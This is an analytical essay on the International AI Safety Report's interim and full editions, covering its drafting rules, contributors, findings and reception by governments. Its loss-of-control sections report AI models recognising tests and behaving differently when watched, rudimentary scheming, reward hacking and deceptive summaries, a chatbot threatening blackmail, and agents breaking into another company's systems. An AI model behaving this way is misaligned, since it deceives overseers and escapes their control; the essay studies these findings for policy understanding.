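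Under the rules, when panel members disagree, the chair and secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides the text. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

One member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used this right in the interim edition. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission, and asked for more on education, democracy and the regulatory options. The full edition has no appendix of differing views.

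Oddly, the rules give this right only to panel members, and not to the writers or senior advisers, who include most of the leading researchers involved. A government's nominee can record an objection, but a professor who drafted a chapter and lost an argument about it can only accept the text or resign. Both editions partly make up for this with a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of any particular contributor. This protects dissenters, but it also means readers cannot tell who disagreed.

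In the full edition, Bengio and his co-writers explain that the report may not recommend policies because policymakers must choose how to balance opportunities against risks, and how much caution to show when a risk is ambiguous. Those choices depend on values as well as evidence, and AI scientists have no special authority over values. This rule probably also made it easier for governments as different as those of the United States, China and Saudi Arabia to nominate people to the same panel.

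The report did not entirely avoid making recommendations, though the ones it made were mild and few people would object to them. In the conclusion of the interim edition, Bengio and his co-writers invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof. They said it implied an "urgent need" to build consensus and to put resources into the risks. The full edition drops the principle but still asserts an urgent need for international agreement and for resources.

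### Where the rules depart from the IPCC

British ministers presented the IPCC as their model for the report, but governments had a much smaller role in it. The IPCC's member governments elect the scientists who select its authors, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. For the AI report, one government chose the chair, the chair chose the writers, and the text did not need government approval.

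Government delegates did not vote on the text, which gave the scientists more freedom because no delegation could weaken a sentence it disliked. Bengio wrote that Britain had agreed to the writers' complete independence, which mattered to him. He also had more control over the wording than any one scientist has over the wording of an IPCC report. But without a vote, governments can easily disown the text.

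Outsiders can also see less of the process. Under the rules, it should be "open and publicly known", but the secretariat doesn't have to publish drafts, reviewers' comments or the writers' replies. Outsiders can read Seoighe's objection, but not the objections that Bengio accepted or those that members dropped after he rejected them.

The rules also contain no equivalent of the IPCC's fixed scale of confidence terms. Writers are asked to state clearly where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. They therefore use phrases such as "broad consensus" and "some experts" without saying how many experts these cover. This omission matters a great deal for the probability of losing control of AI, though hardly at all for established harms such as AI-assisted fraud.

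Some of these differences come from haste. The interim edition appeared about six months after it was commissioned, whereas an IPCC assessment takes years. Bengio acknowledged in a closing note that the short deadline had forced difficult decisions about procedure and meant leaving out important issues. With a slower process, much of the evidence would have been out of date on publication.

### The 96 contributors

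The full edition credits 96 experts. They include Bengio, the scientific lead Sören Mindermann of Mila, and the lead writer Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank. The rest are 28 other writers, 32 senior advisers and the 33 panel members. More than half of the panel worked for governments, public agencies or international bodies, although the British government and the universities often describe such groups simply as scientists.

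Most of the report's geographical breadth comes from its panel, which includes members from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, India and Indonesia. None of the writers worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America or India, so people from those regions had much more opportunity to comment on the text than to draft it.

Seven of the report's contributors also co-wrote the *Science* paper: Bengio, Mindermann, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. They make up 28% of that paper's authors but 7% of the report's contributors. Six of them had worked on the interim edition, and Hinton joined for the full one. Their share of the contributors understates their importance, since Bengio had the final say, Mindermann was the scientific lead, and the other five were senior advisers. However, the lead writer and 28 other writers drafted most of the text,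 and none of them had signed the *Science* paper.

Several well-known sceptics also took part. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who disputes forecasts of human extinction from AI, was a senior adviser for both editions. His Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group for the full edition. Deborah Raji, best known for auditing the harms of AI systems already in use, was a writer for both editions.

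Their names are good evidence that Bengio did not simply gather people who agreed with him, but not that the three endorse the result. The writers did not sign individual chapters, the disclaimer covers everyone, and the three had no way under the rules to print a dissent. The report is therefore not evidence that Narayanan thinks loss of control is a serious danger, or that Hinton thinks that view is only one opinion among several.

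The sceptics do seem to have influenced one passage. The full edition has a new chapter on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The chapter reports a high-level consensus that people should judge such a release by its "marginal" risk, the danger it adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. Kapoor, Narayanan and several other people who worked on the report had argued for this test in early 2024. It generally makes open release look less alarming, because a model that repeats what anyone can find on the internet adds little risk.

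Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but he invited them to submit evidence for the full edition because they do much of the research and know the most about their own systems. Reviewers from 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, commented on the full edition, as did 19 civil society organisations. OpenAI is not among the companies listed. The report marks every source that came from an AI company with an asterisk, so readers can see how much of the evidence on a given risk comes from firms with a commercial interest.

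### What the writers concluded about loss of control

Loss of control takes up about ten of the nearly one hundred pages on risks. The rest cover subjects such as deepfakes, bias, jobs, privacy, copyright and energy use. In the *Science* paper, by contrast, nearly everything leads up to extreme risk.

The report's central statement on the likelihood of loss of control describes three expert views. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. The report doesn't give a probability for any of these views or the number of experts who hold each one. The median of 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers could equally be called "modest" or low.

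This wording makes the disagreement clear, and inventing a consensus would have been wrong. But it lets a minister pick whichever of the three groups suits the government's policy. It also appears to give all three positions equal weight, which would be misleading if one had far more support than the others.

Agreement was much firmer about the AI systems of the time. The International AI Safety Report states that these systems could not undermine human control, and that experts agreed their abilities were too limited to create any meaningful risk of this kind. This is the report's clearest consensus on an extreme risk, and it is reassuring, but it covers only systems available by early December 2024, when the writing ended.

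The *International AI Safety Report* spends most of the chapter on what it calls active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, the other route described in the *Science* paper, people hand over too many decisions to AI. Studies of other automated systems have documented many cases of people relying on them complacently. The report acknowledges that researchers have studied passive loss of control much less than the active kind.

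The likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether future AI systems will be able to undermine human control and whether they would use that ability. Both conditions are necessary, so an expert can be confident that AI will become extremely capable and still think loss of control unlikely. Many public arguments on the subject don't distinguish between the two conditions.

#### Whether AI systems will have the abilities

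The report lists ten abilities of an AI system that could matter in some combination, including deceiving people, evading oversight, recognising when it is being tested, copying itself, carrying out cyberattacks and improving other AI systems. Nobody knows which combination would be enough. That would also depend on the system's access and on how good the safeguards were, which some advances in AI could improve.

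OpenAI tested o1, a model it released in 2024, for all ten capabilities, or commissioned others to do so, and found rudimentary versions of several. An outside organisation reported that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. The International AI Safety Report describes these advances as modest.

The International AI Safety Report says that nobody can rule out AI gaining the necessary abilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but that this is unlikely if progress is slower. The contributors disagreed about how fast progress will be, and considered slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress all compatible with the evidence.

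#### Whether AI systems would use them

An AI system might undermine human control because someone told it to. The International AI Safety Report notes that one person with a sufficiently capable system could instruct it to resist interference and ignore later orders, and that researchers have done little work on safeguards against this. The report found limited evidence on how many people would want to give such instructions.

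The more common worry is misalignment, meaning that a system uses its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Existing systems show some of it. An early version of one chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, though nobody had designed it to make threats. In one study, people with limited time rated an AI system's text summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, including invented quotations that the raters believed.

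Such failures matter for extreme risk only if they are early signs of worse ones. The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence on this as mixed. More capable systems may find more ways to exploit bad feedback, and their work will be harder for people to judge. But training on human feedback has so far reduced some kinds of misbehaviour, such as offensive answers, and AI can help people give better feedback.

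The hardest case to rule out is a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. The International AI Safety Report compares it to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only when its owner is home. A system that can tell whether it is being observed could in principle learn to do the same. Researchers had mostly studied this in artificial settings, so nobody could say how likely it was in practice.

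The chapter uses some of the same evidence as the *Science* paper but qualifies it more. Both cite the experiment in which an agent learned to run to the end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin. Bengio and his co-writers add that there is little evidence that this kind of error is a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. Both texts also rely on mathematical results about why a capable system might avoid human control. The chapter notes that some key mathematical models wrongly treat every way a system could generalise from its training as equally likely, and that researchers can't directly observe whether today's AI has "goals" in the sense the mathematics requires.

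These are serious qualifications, and readers of the *Science* paper would have benefited from them. The report is longer, but I suspect the rules mattered more than the length, because they required writers to present the dispute objectively and acknowledge the limits of the evidence, while a policy article is meant to make a case.

The International AI Safety Report is similarly careful about the consequences of losing control. It says some researchers think loss of control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, much as human control of the environment has threatened other species. It also notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and that researchers have described the routes to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". The route from loss of control to catastrophe is also the weakest step in the *Science* paper's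 argument, and the full report does not strengthen it.

### What changed between the two editions

The writers revised much of the text in the eight months between the interim and full editions. On extreme risks, the changes mostly went in the direction of greater concern:

| | Interim edition, May 2024 | Full edition, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI, even if it is clearly causing harm | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
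| The middle group of experts | See a "low-likelihood" risk | See a "modest-likelihood" risk |
| The 2023 statement on extinction | Does not explicitly mention loss of control | Loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign |
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current AI adds to this risk | In some tests, AI planned their production better than experts with internet access |
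| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI has found and exploited some software flaws on its own |

The last two rows are based on new experiments. OpenAI had also raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The International AI Safety Report still cautioned that making such weapons takes a lot of expertise and resources, and that much of the relevant research is secret. Even so, within eight months the evidence on deliberate misuse had grown considerably more than the evidence on loss of control.

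The change from "low" to "modest" is harder to justify. The writers cite no poll showing that the middle group had changed its mind, and the advances they describe in the relevant abilities were small. Opinion may have shifted, or the larger group of writers (29, up from 16) may have preferred another word. With a fixed scale of terms, as in IPCC reports, they would have had to say what the change meant.

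The full edition's account of the extinction statement is worse than the interim edition's. The statement doesn't say how AI would cause extinction. Many signatories surely had loss of control in mind, but the interim edition correctly noted that the text doesn't mention it. The interim edition also warned that scientists' opinions cannot replace research on the risk. The chapter in the full edition omits this warning, although it still lists the main gaps in the evidence and calls the probability unusually contested.

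### The evidence dilemma

The full edition of the International AI Safety Report introduced the term "evidence dilemma". According to the report, AI can improve so suddenly that governments will often have to make decisions about a new risk before there is much evidence on it.

The International AI Safety Report gives the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools that waited for solid data had no time to prepare. They more or less recovered, so the example shows how fast a risk can arrive but not how bad a late response would be. The stakes would be much higher for loss of control. According to the report, if progress is extremely fast and systems learn to hide their misalignment, waiting until the danger is clear may not leave enough time to solve the technical problems.

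The report describes two ways to soften the dilemma, which are essentially the if-then commitments and safety cases that Bengio and his co-authors had recommended in *Science*. Its rules don't allow it to recommend them, so it presents them as things that companies and governments are already doing that "may reduce this dilemma". A minister who reads the passage will still come away with much the same two ideas.

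The dilemma between acting too soon and acting too late is real, and it was useful to name it. The summary in the key findings leans towards early action, though, because it presents wasted effort as the risk of acting too soon and disaster as the risk of acting too late. Acting too soon can also do damage, for instance by delaying a medical use of AI or entrenching the companies that can afford to comply. The chapter on loss of control is fairer, and includes the costs of preparation and the chance that the risk never materialises among the things policymakers should weigh. But the report excludes the benefits of AI from its scope, so it contains little that would help anyone estimate what might be lost by acting early.

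### The chair's note on o3

The report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a two-page note at the front of the report.

Bengio wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one test of abstract reasoning, it had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. The gain seemed to come partly from letting the model use more computing power on each problem. This is expensive, but a cheaper model from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggested that the cost would fall. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that readers should consider this when reading all of the report's risk assessments.

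He cautioned that there was no public information on how o3 performed in real work, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. He also wrote that better AI could help prevent malfunctions and misuse.

Adding the note was right, because the report would otherwise have looked dated on the day it came out. The note also shows how much depended on the chair. Several of the key findings refer to it, including those on the pace of progress and the evidence dilemma, so one person's reading of a few weeks of news qualifies conclusions that 96 people had worked on. The label "Chair's note" at least makes clear whose judgement it is. His admission that he had misjudged the test is more informative than it may look, because many of the disputes in the report depend on how well experts can predict what AI will do next.

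### Seoul, Paris and the response

The interim edition appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said it would play "a substantial role" in the talks, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The report must have come too late to shape the main result, the companies' safety commitments. It probably influenced the talks more by giving delegates common terms and facts. Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's minister for science, asked in his foreword for ways of reducing risk that would suit developing countries as well as rich ones.

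Scientists, companies, civil society groups and officials sent in comments over the following months, and the full edition addresses some of the criticism. It covers the global divide in AI research at greater length, as Bengio had promised. The writers also added to the key findings that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and that AI "does not happen to us", because people's choices will determine its future. This seems to be a reply to Seoighe, who had complained of a bleak tone and was still on the panel when the full edition came out. His request for a survey of regulatory options was less successful. The writers say they do not comment on which policies might be appropriate, and such a survey would have come close to that.

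His complaint about the tone was only partly fair. The mandate had asked for a report on risks, which will always be gloomier than a report on AI as a whole. But many ministers would read no other scientific document on AI, and they could easily mistake a list of possible harms for an overall verdict on the technology. The full edition tries to prevent this by saying near the beginning that AI is usually helpful and that sound policy must consider its benefits too.

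The full edition came out on 29 January 2025. The Guardian's headline mentioned its findings on jobs, climate and cyberwar, which reflected the report's breadth. A week later, a Sky News headline described a "godfather" of AI warning that an arms race could amplify the dangers of "superhuman" systems. Despite the disclaimer, some of the public would hear about an assessment by 96 people mainly as the opinion of its chair.

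Politics had also changed by the time the report came out, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. The previous administration had nominated the American panel member, an official at the Department of Commerce. The French hosts had named their meeting the AI Action Summit, and it covered investment and public services as much as safety. In Paris on 11 February, US vice-president JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

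About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India, endorsed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Their refusal was not a rejection of the report, a separate document that required no signatures. Britain had funded the report's secretariat, and its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had written the foreword with the French minister Clara Chappaz. In it, they promised to support "bold and ambitious action" on the risks of AI. Two weeks later, their governments failed to agree on the summit's statement, which committed them to very little.

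## The second International AI Safety Report and the absence of United States backing

Bengio's team published the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before an AI summit in Delhi. The team reported that AI had kept improving quickly, that evidence for several risks had grown, and that safeguards were improving but still fell short. The United States government had nominated an adviser for the first edition but declined to back the second.

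### The two Key Updates of 2025

The first edition needed a last-minute note on OpenAI's o3 model because AI had advanced in the weeks before publication. In 2025 the team began publishing shorter reports, called Key Updates, between full editions. In the foreword to the October update, Bengio wrote that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. The update's writers also argued in an opinion piece that the field was moving far too fast for one report a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview on Transformer, the news site that published the piece.

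The October update covers new capabilities and what they mean for risk. Bengio and his co-authors trace many of the year's biggest gains to "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem in steps and use extra computing power on each answer. Models from early 2024 answered under 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-level questions. By August 2025 the best model answered about 26%. Within a year, the programming tasks that AI could finish half the time went from those that would take a person 18 minutes to those that would take over two hours.

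The second International AI Safety Report also gives good reasons to discount some of these scores. Models had apparently memorised part of one popular programming test, since up to 35% of their output matched its problems word for word, against 18% for similar tasks elsewhere. In a simulated software firm, the best agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

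The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in November. It reviews research on technical and non-technical ways to manage AI risks. The February edition devotes fifty pages to the same subject. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that tricking a model into giving harmful answers has become harder, though users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. They suggest using several safeguards together, so that one may catch what another misses.

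### A narrower report from a new team

Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French institute Inria led the writing of the 2026 edition. None of its 33 writers had signed the *Science* paper, though six people who had signed it took part as chair or advisers. The sceptics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan stayed on. Eighteen companies and other industry organisations reviewed drafts, up from 14, and OpenAI was now among them.

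The team narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. Bengio said the team did this because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, could cover the rest.

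That is a reasonable division of labour, but it gives extreme risks a larger share of the text. Loss of control takes up eight of the 52 pages on risks, or about 15%, up from roughly a tenth in 2025. Loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons together fill 42% of those pages. The shift comes from a decision about scope, not from a finding that extreme risks had grown faster than bias or privacy violations.

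The October update still carried a disclaimer that the text "does not represent" the views of the chair, the writers or the supporting governments. Read literally, this meant that the report didn't represent the views of its own writers. In November the team changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent", which it kept in February.

The report now states that the Expert Advisory Panel, the group of government nominees, "provided technical feedback only", and adds that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. These statements make it easier for a government to nominate someone without seeming to approve of the conclusions, but they also make the panel's membership weaker evidence of international agreement. Both already appear in the October update, so the team did not add them after the American refusal became public. They may still reflect the concerns of one or more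 governments, but no public evidence shows which ones.

### How the findings changed in a year

The wording became much firmer on some extreme risks than on others:

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Existing AI is too limited to create a meaningful risk | Test-aware models potentially raise the risk after release | Existing AI lacks the capabilities, but is improving in relevant areas |
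| Biological weapons | In some tests, AI planned production better than experts with internet access | AI "could soon" assist users; evidence is "limited and contested" | AI may help substantially more than the internet alone; larger studies must confirm this |
| Behaviour under test | Researchers have studied it mostly in artificial settings | A small number of studies, mainly in laboratories | It has become "more common" for models to recognise tests |
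| Future pace | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | No forecast for AI in general | Anything from a standstill to acceleration by 2030 |

#### Biological weapons

The case for concern about biological weapons is based partly on a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The study tested practical knowledge that people usually learn by working in a lab. But giving good advice about an experiment is very different from helping someone carry out an attack.

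Uplift studies test more directly whether AI helps people make weapons. They compare people who have access to AI with people who have only the internet, usually on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which AI systems without the usual safeguards gave substantial help. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, and their results were generally not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues note that those studies were small, may have used unrepresentative participants and soon became outdated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped pay for another study but had not yet reported its results.

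The 2026 edition also covers specialised AI tools for biology. Researchers had used one to design a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections as a precaution. Anthropic and OpenAI said they couldn't rule out that their models would help people make such weapons, which is a much weaker claim than having shown that they would. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or gives novices abilities they would otherwise lack. It is also still hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials holds attackers back.

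The firmer wording on biological weapons therefore has some basis, but the evidence is still limited. In medicine, one positive study would not normally settle a question after several null results.

#### Models that recognise tests

In October the writers said there was preliminary evidence that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour, and cited research which found that models were not yet skilled enough at such deception to cause harm in actual use. In February they listed this behaviour as one of the main developments of the year. Models had also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests to get a good score without doing the task as intended.

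The executive summary doesn't say how common either behaviour is. Bengio told TIME that researchers had studied models' written reasoning and found that the difference between their behaviour in tests and in use was "not a coincidence". This is useful evidence, but the October update warned that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

This finding also affects how far the others can be trusted. The report's reassurance that current AI can't escape human control depends largely on tests of what AI can do. If models increasingly recognise those tests, the reassurance is less reliable, and the 2026 edition would have been better had it made that connection more prominent.

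#### Loss of control

The main judgement on loss of control barely changed. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems pose no immediate risk of this kind, but that policymakers must prepare for one "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". There was more laboratory evidence of deception, and AI had improved at autonomous work, but they still could not say whether today's abilities and tendencies would develop into something people couldn't control. Their explanation of how AI acquires bad goals still relies on older examples, including the video game experiment with the coin.

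The most useful addition is the point that AI's danger depends on where people deploy it, specifically how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself onto new machines, which a customer service chatbot has no opportunity to do. This matters for policy because a company can restrict an agent's permissions even if nobody knows how to guarantee its goals.

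#### The pace of progress

The 2026 edition is firmer about what AI agents can do. The 2025 edition said that they "fail when the task requires many steps or becomes more complex", as quoted in Knott's seminar slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*. A year later, agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes.

"Reliably" here means 80% of the time. This task length had doubled about every seven months for six years. If it kept doubling at that rate from 30 minutes at the start of 2026, it would reach about 58 hours, or seven working days, by the start of 2030. The writers caution that the test tasks are tidier than real work, and that an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs.

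The writers are no more certain about the future than they were in 2025. The second International AI Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, all of which they consider plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI still needs close human support. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks in general. The writers see "little expert consensus" on which is most likely.

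In a new pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction.

This chapter's summary says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the main text says that current growth of about five times a year would multiply it by roughly 3,000. The smaller figure matches three years of such growth and the larger one five, so they seem to rest on different start or end dates.

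### How much convergence there was

TIME quoted the 2026 edition as reporting "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings, which is a fair description of its findings about existing AI. The report lists five things that most experts agree AI can do, such as holding a conversation in many languages, and five that most agree it cannot, such as carrying out multi-day projects on its own. It presents no poll to support "most experts", but anyone with access to the models can check many of these claims. The documented use of AI by criminals and state-linked hackers is also hard to dispute.

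The second International AI Safety Report shows no agreement on the questions that matter most for extreme risk. It describes disagreement among experts about how fast AI will improve and whether it will speed up its own development. The report also leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. It has better evidence about some of the steps towards loss of control, but no agreed estimate of the overall danger. The only belief it attributes to all contributors is that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary, which hardly anyone would deny.

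Shared experiments make the debate healthier. In Miller's terms, researchers who run the same tests on the same models come closer to sharing standards of evidence. But they can agree that a model detected that it was being tested and still disagree about whether this makes a catastrophe more likely.

The lack of a fixed scale for uncertainty remains a problem. The October update quotes a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027, and explains that the phrase means a probability of at least 95%. Bengio and his co-authors gave no such probabilities for their own conclusions, so readers can't tell how confident they were.

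### The American refusal

Bengio confirmed to TIME that the United States had declined to support the 2026 edition. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, named in the first edition, did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

"Sign" probably means agreeing to be listed among the governments that nominated advisers, because governments do not vote on the text. The October update described a panel with members from 30 countries. The February edition lists 29, not including the United States. The difference is consistent with a single late withdrawal but does not prove one, because the list may be incomplete.

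TIME left open whether the administration objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements. There is some support for each explanation.

The report's content might well have bothered American officials. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, which cites the Times, the United States insisted before the Paris summit of 2025 that the joint statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The 2026 edition no longer covers environmental effects, but has a chapter on loss of control and describes itself as a complement to the UN's panel. No American official is known to have named a passage the government could not accept.

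A general retreat from international bodies would also explain the refusal. TIME noted that the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, and the country later voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. At the Delhi summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026). The safety report proposes no system of global governance, but it grew out of the same series of summits, and officials may have seen it as part of an effort to create one.

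These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence doesn't show which one mattered more. The government's later behaviour shows only that its attitude lasted. In the autumn of 2026, France tried to set up a G7 group to test advanced AI and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six members in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe story. An unnamed White House official called the French plan vague and worried about bureaucracy.

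The refusal had little effect on the science. Nine of the 33 writers worked at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text. TIME called the refusal largely symbolic, and Bengio said only that the more consensus there was around the world, the better. The political effect is probably larger, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the government best placed to regulate them did not back the report.

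### What other governments did with it

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, and the organisers planned to showcase it at the Delhi summit. His priorities differed somewhat from the writers'. He stressed fair access to data and computing power, and tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and capable institutions. During the summit he said there was "huge consensus" on its declaration and that he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it. Endorsing the declaration would not mean endorsing the report's findings, however, and Bengio had told Transformer that he didn't expect treaties to come out of Delhi.

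Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* summarises a discussion of the report, apparently at the summit, between Bengio, digital ministers and Alondra Nelson, one of the report's senior advisers. Speakers called for clear criteria for testing AI, independent auditors and international agreements, but didn't commit their governments to any of these.

Britain did the most to produce the report. Its AI Security Institute ran the secretariat with Mila, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the report "an essential tool for policymakers". Britain's strong support does not commit it to any regulation.

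China also kept a nominee on the panel. China Daily, a state newspaper, highlighted the report's account of China's AI safety framework and of voluntary pledges by 17 Chinese companies. This shows how a government can use a neutral description of its policies as a kind of international recognition, which would be harder if the report graded them.

Australia and the European Union also nominated panel members, which did not commit them to any further action. The EU had adopted its AI Act before either full edition of the report came out. In October 2026 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That month about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI with advanced hacking abilities (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Bengio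 can sign such a letter as a scientist, but he cannot include its proposal in the safety report he chairs.

The report also reached people outside government. For example, Daystar University in Kenya hosted a release event, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. But it is hard to point to a law or treaty adopted because of the 2026 edition. Some of the safety rules the report describes came from legislation already under way.

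### Weaknesses of the 2026 edition

Much of the evidence on the most serious risks comes from the companies that sell the technology. The report marks company sources with an asterisk, including the uplift study that found substantial help with weapons tasks and every source for the graph comparing AI with experts on such tasks. A company may want its model to look impressive or safe, and outsiders often can't repeat its tests. The writers complain that the public knows little about how companies develop and test leading models, especially those used only inside the company.

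The October update acknowledges another gap, which is that many studies of AI and biological weapons lacked peer review or independent replication. A report on such a fast-moving subject can't wait for journals, but it shouldn't present preliminary results too confidently. This report mostly avoids doing so, with some exceptions. For example, the October update says that an AI system found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws in a hacking competition, meaning flaws that the organisers had planted. The February summary says that an agent in a competition, apparently the same one, found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which sounds considerably stronger.

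The publicity also went further. In its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the chair's office announced that AI could complete some programming tasks that take people "multiple hours". That is true at a 50% success rate, but the report's list of key developments gives half an hour because it uses a stricter 80% success rate.

The 2026 edition still gives little space to the benefits of AI, though it mentions uses in medicine, science and education. It handles the downsides of regulation better than the first edition in one respect. Its account of the evidence dilemma now acknowledges that acting too early can lead to harmful policies as well as ineffective ones.

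Bengio himself seems to recognise that the narrower scope has a drawback. He told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. Vaishnaw writes in the foreword that the edition reviews the concentration of power, but the subject has no section of its own.

### What had dated by late 2026

The second report used evidence published before December 2025, and some of its findings were soon out of date. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart (*Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás*, 2026). The February edition had used only the seven-month figure. Starting from 30-minute tasks, doubling every seven months would lead to tasks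 of seven working days by 2030, while doubling every four months would lead to tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The UN panel also thought AI might become able to do work that takes people days or weeks, so the February list of things AI "cannot" do already needed checking.

Bengio and colleagues reported that companies' safety commitments expanded in 2025, when 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a story about a survey of AI companies, described the opposite trend. Mistral, a French developer, objected that the survey's approach penalised companies that release their models openly. Both reports can be right, since a company may publish a longer safety plan while weakening the promises in it.

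Events tested the finding about loss of control more than any other. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The February edition had used similar factors to analyse the risk.

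Whether the attack proved the February edition wrong depends on how loss of control is defined. People eventually stopped the attack, so it does not meet the edition's definition, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. It comes much closer to meeting the UN panel's definition, which covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The edition may therefore have been right that existing AI lacked the abilities for a full loss of control. But a policymaker who had taken this to mean that serious failures of control were still confined to laboratories would have been wrong within six months.

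The first two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, so a third would be due in early 2027. By late October 2026 there had been no public word of one.

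## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, and the Singapore Consensus

The United States weakened the political standing of the second International AI Safety Report by declining to back it. Two other projects have sought agreement among scientists from rival countries without asking those countries' governments to approve the result. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a few dozen scientists and policy experts meet in private for two to four days and sign a joint statement. Singapore's government hosted a larger conference for the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, where participants commented on a draft list of research problems.

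### Five closed meetings

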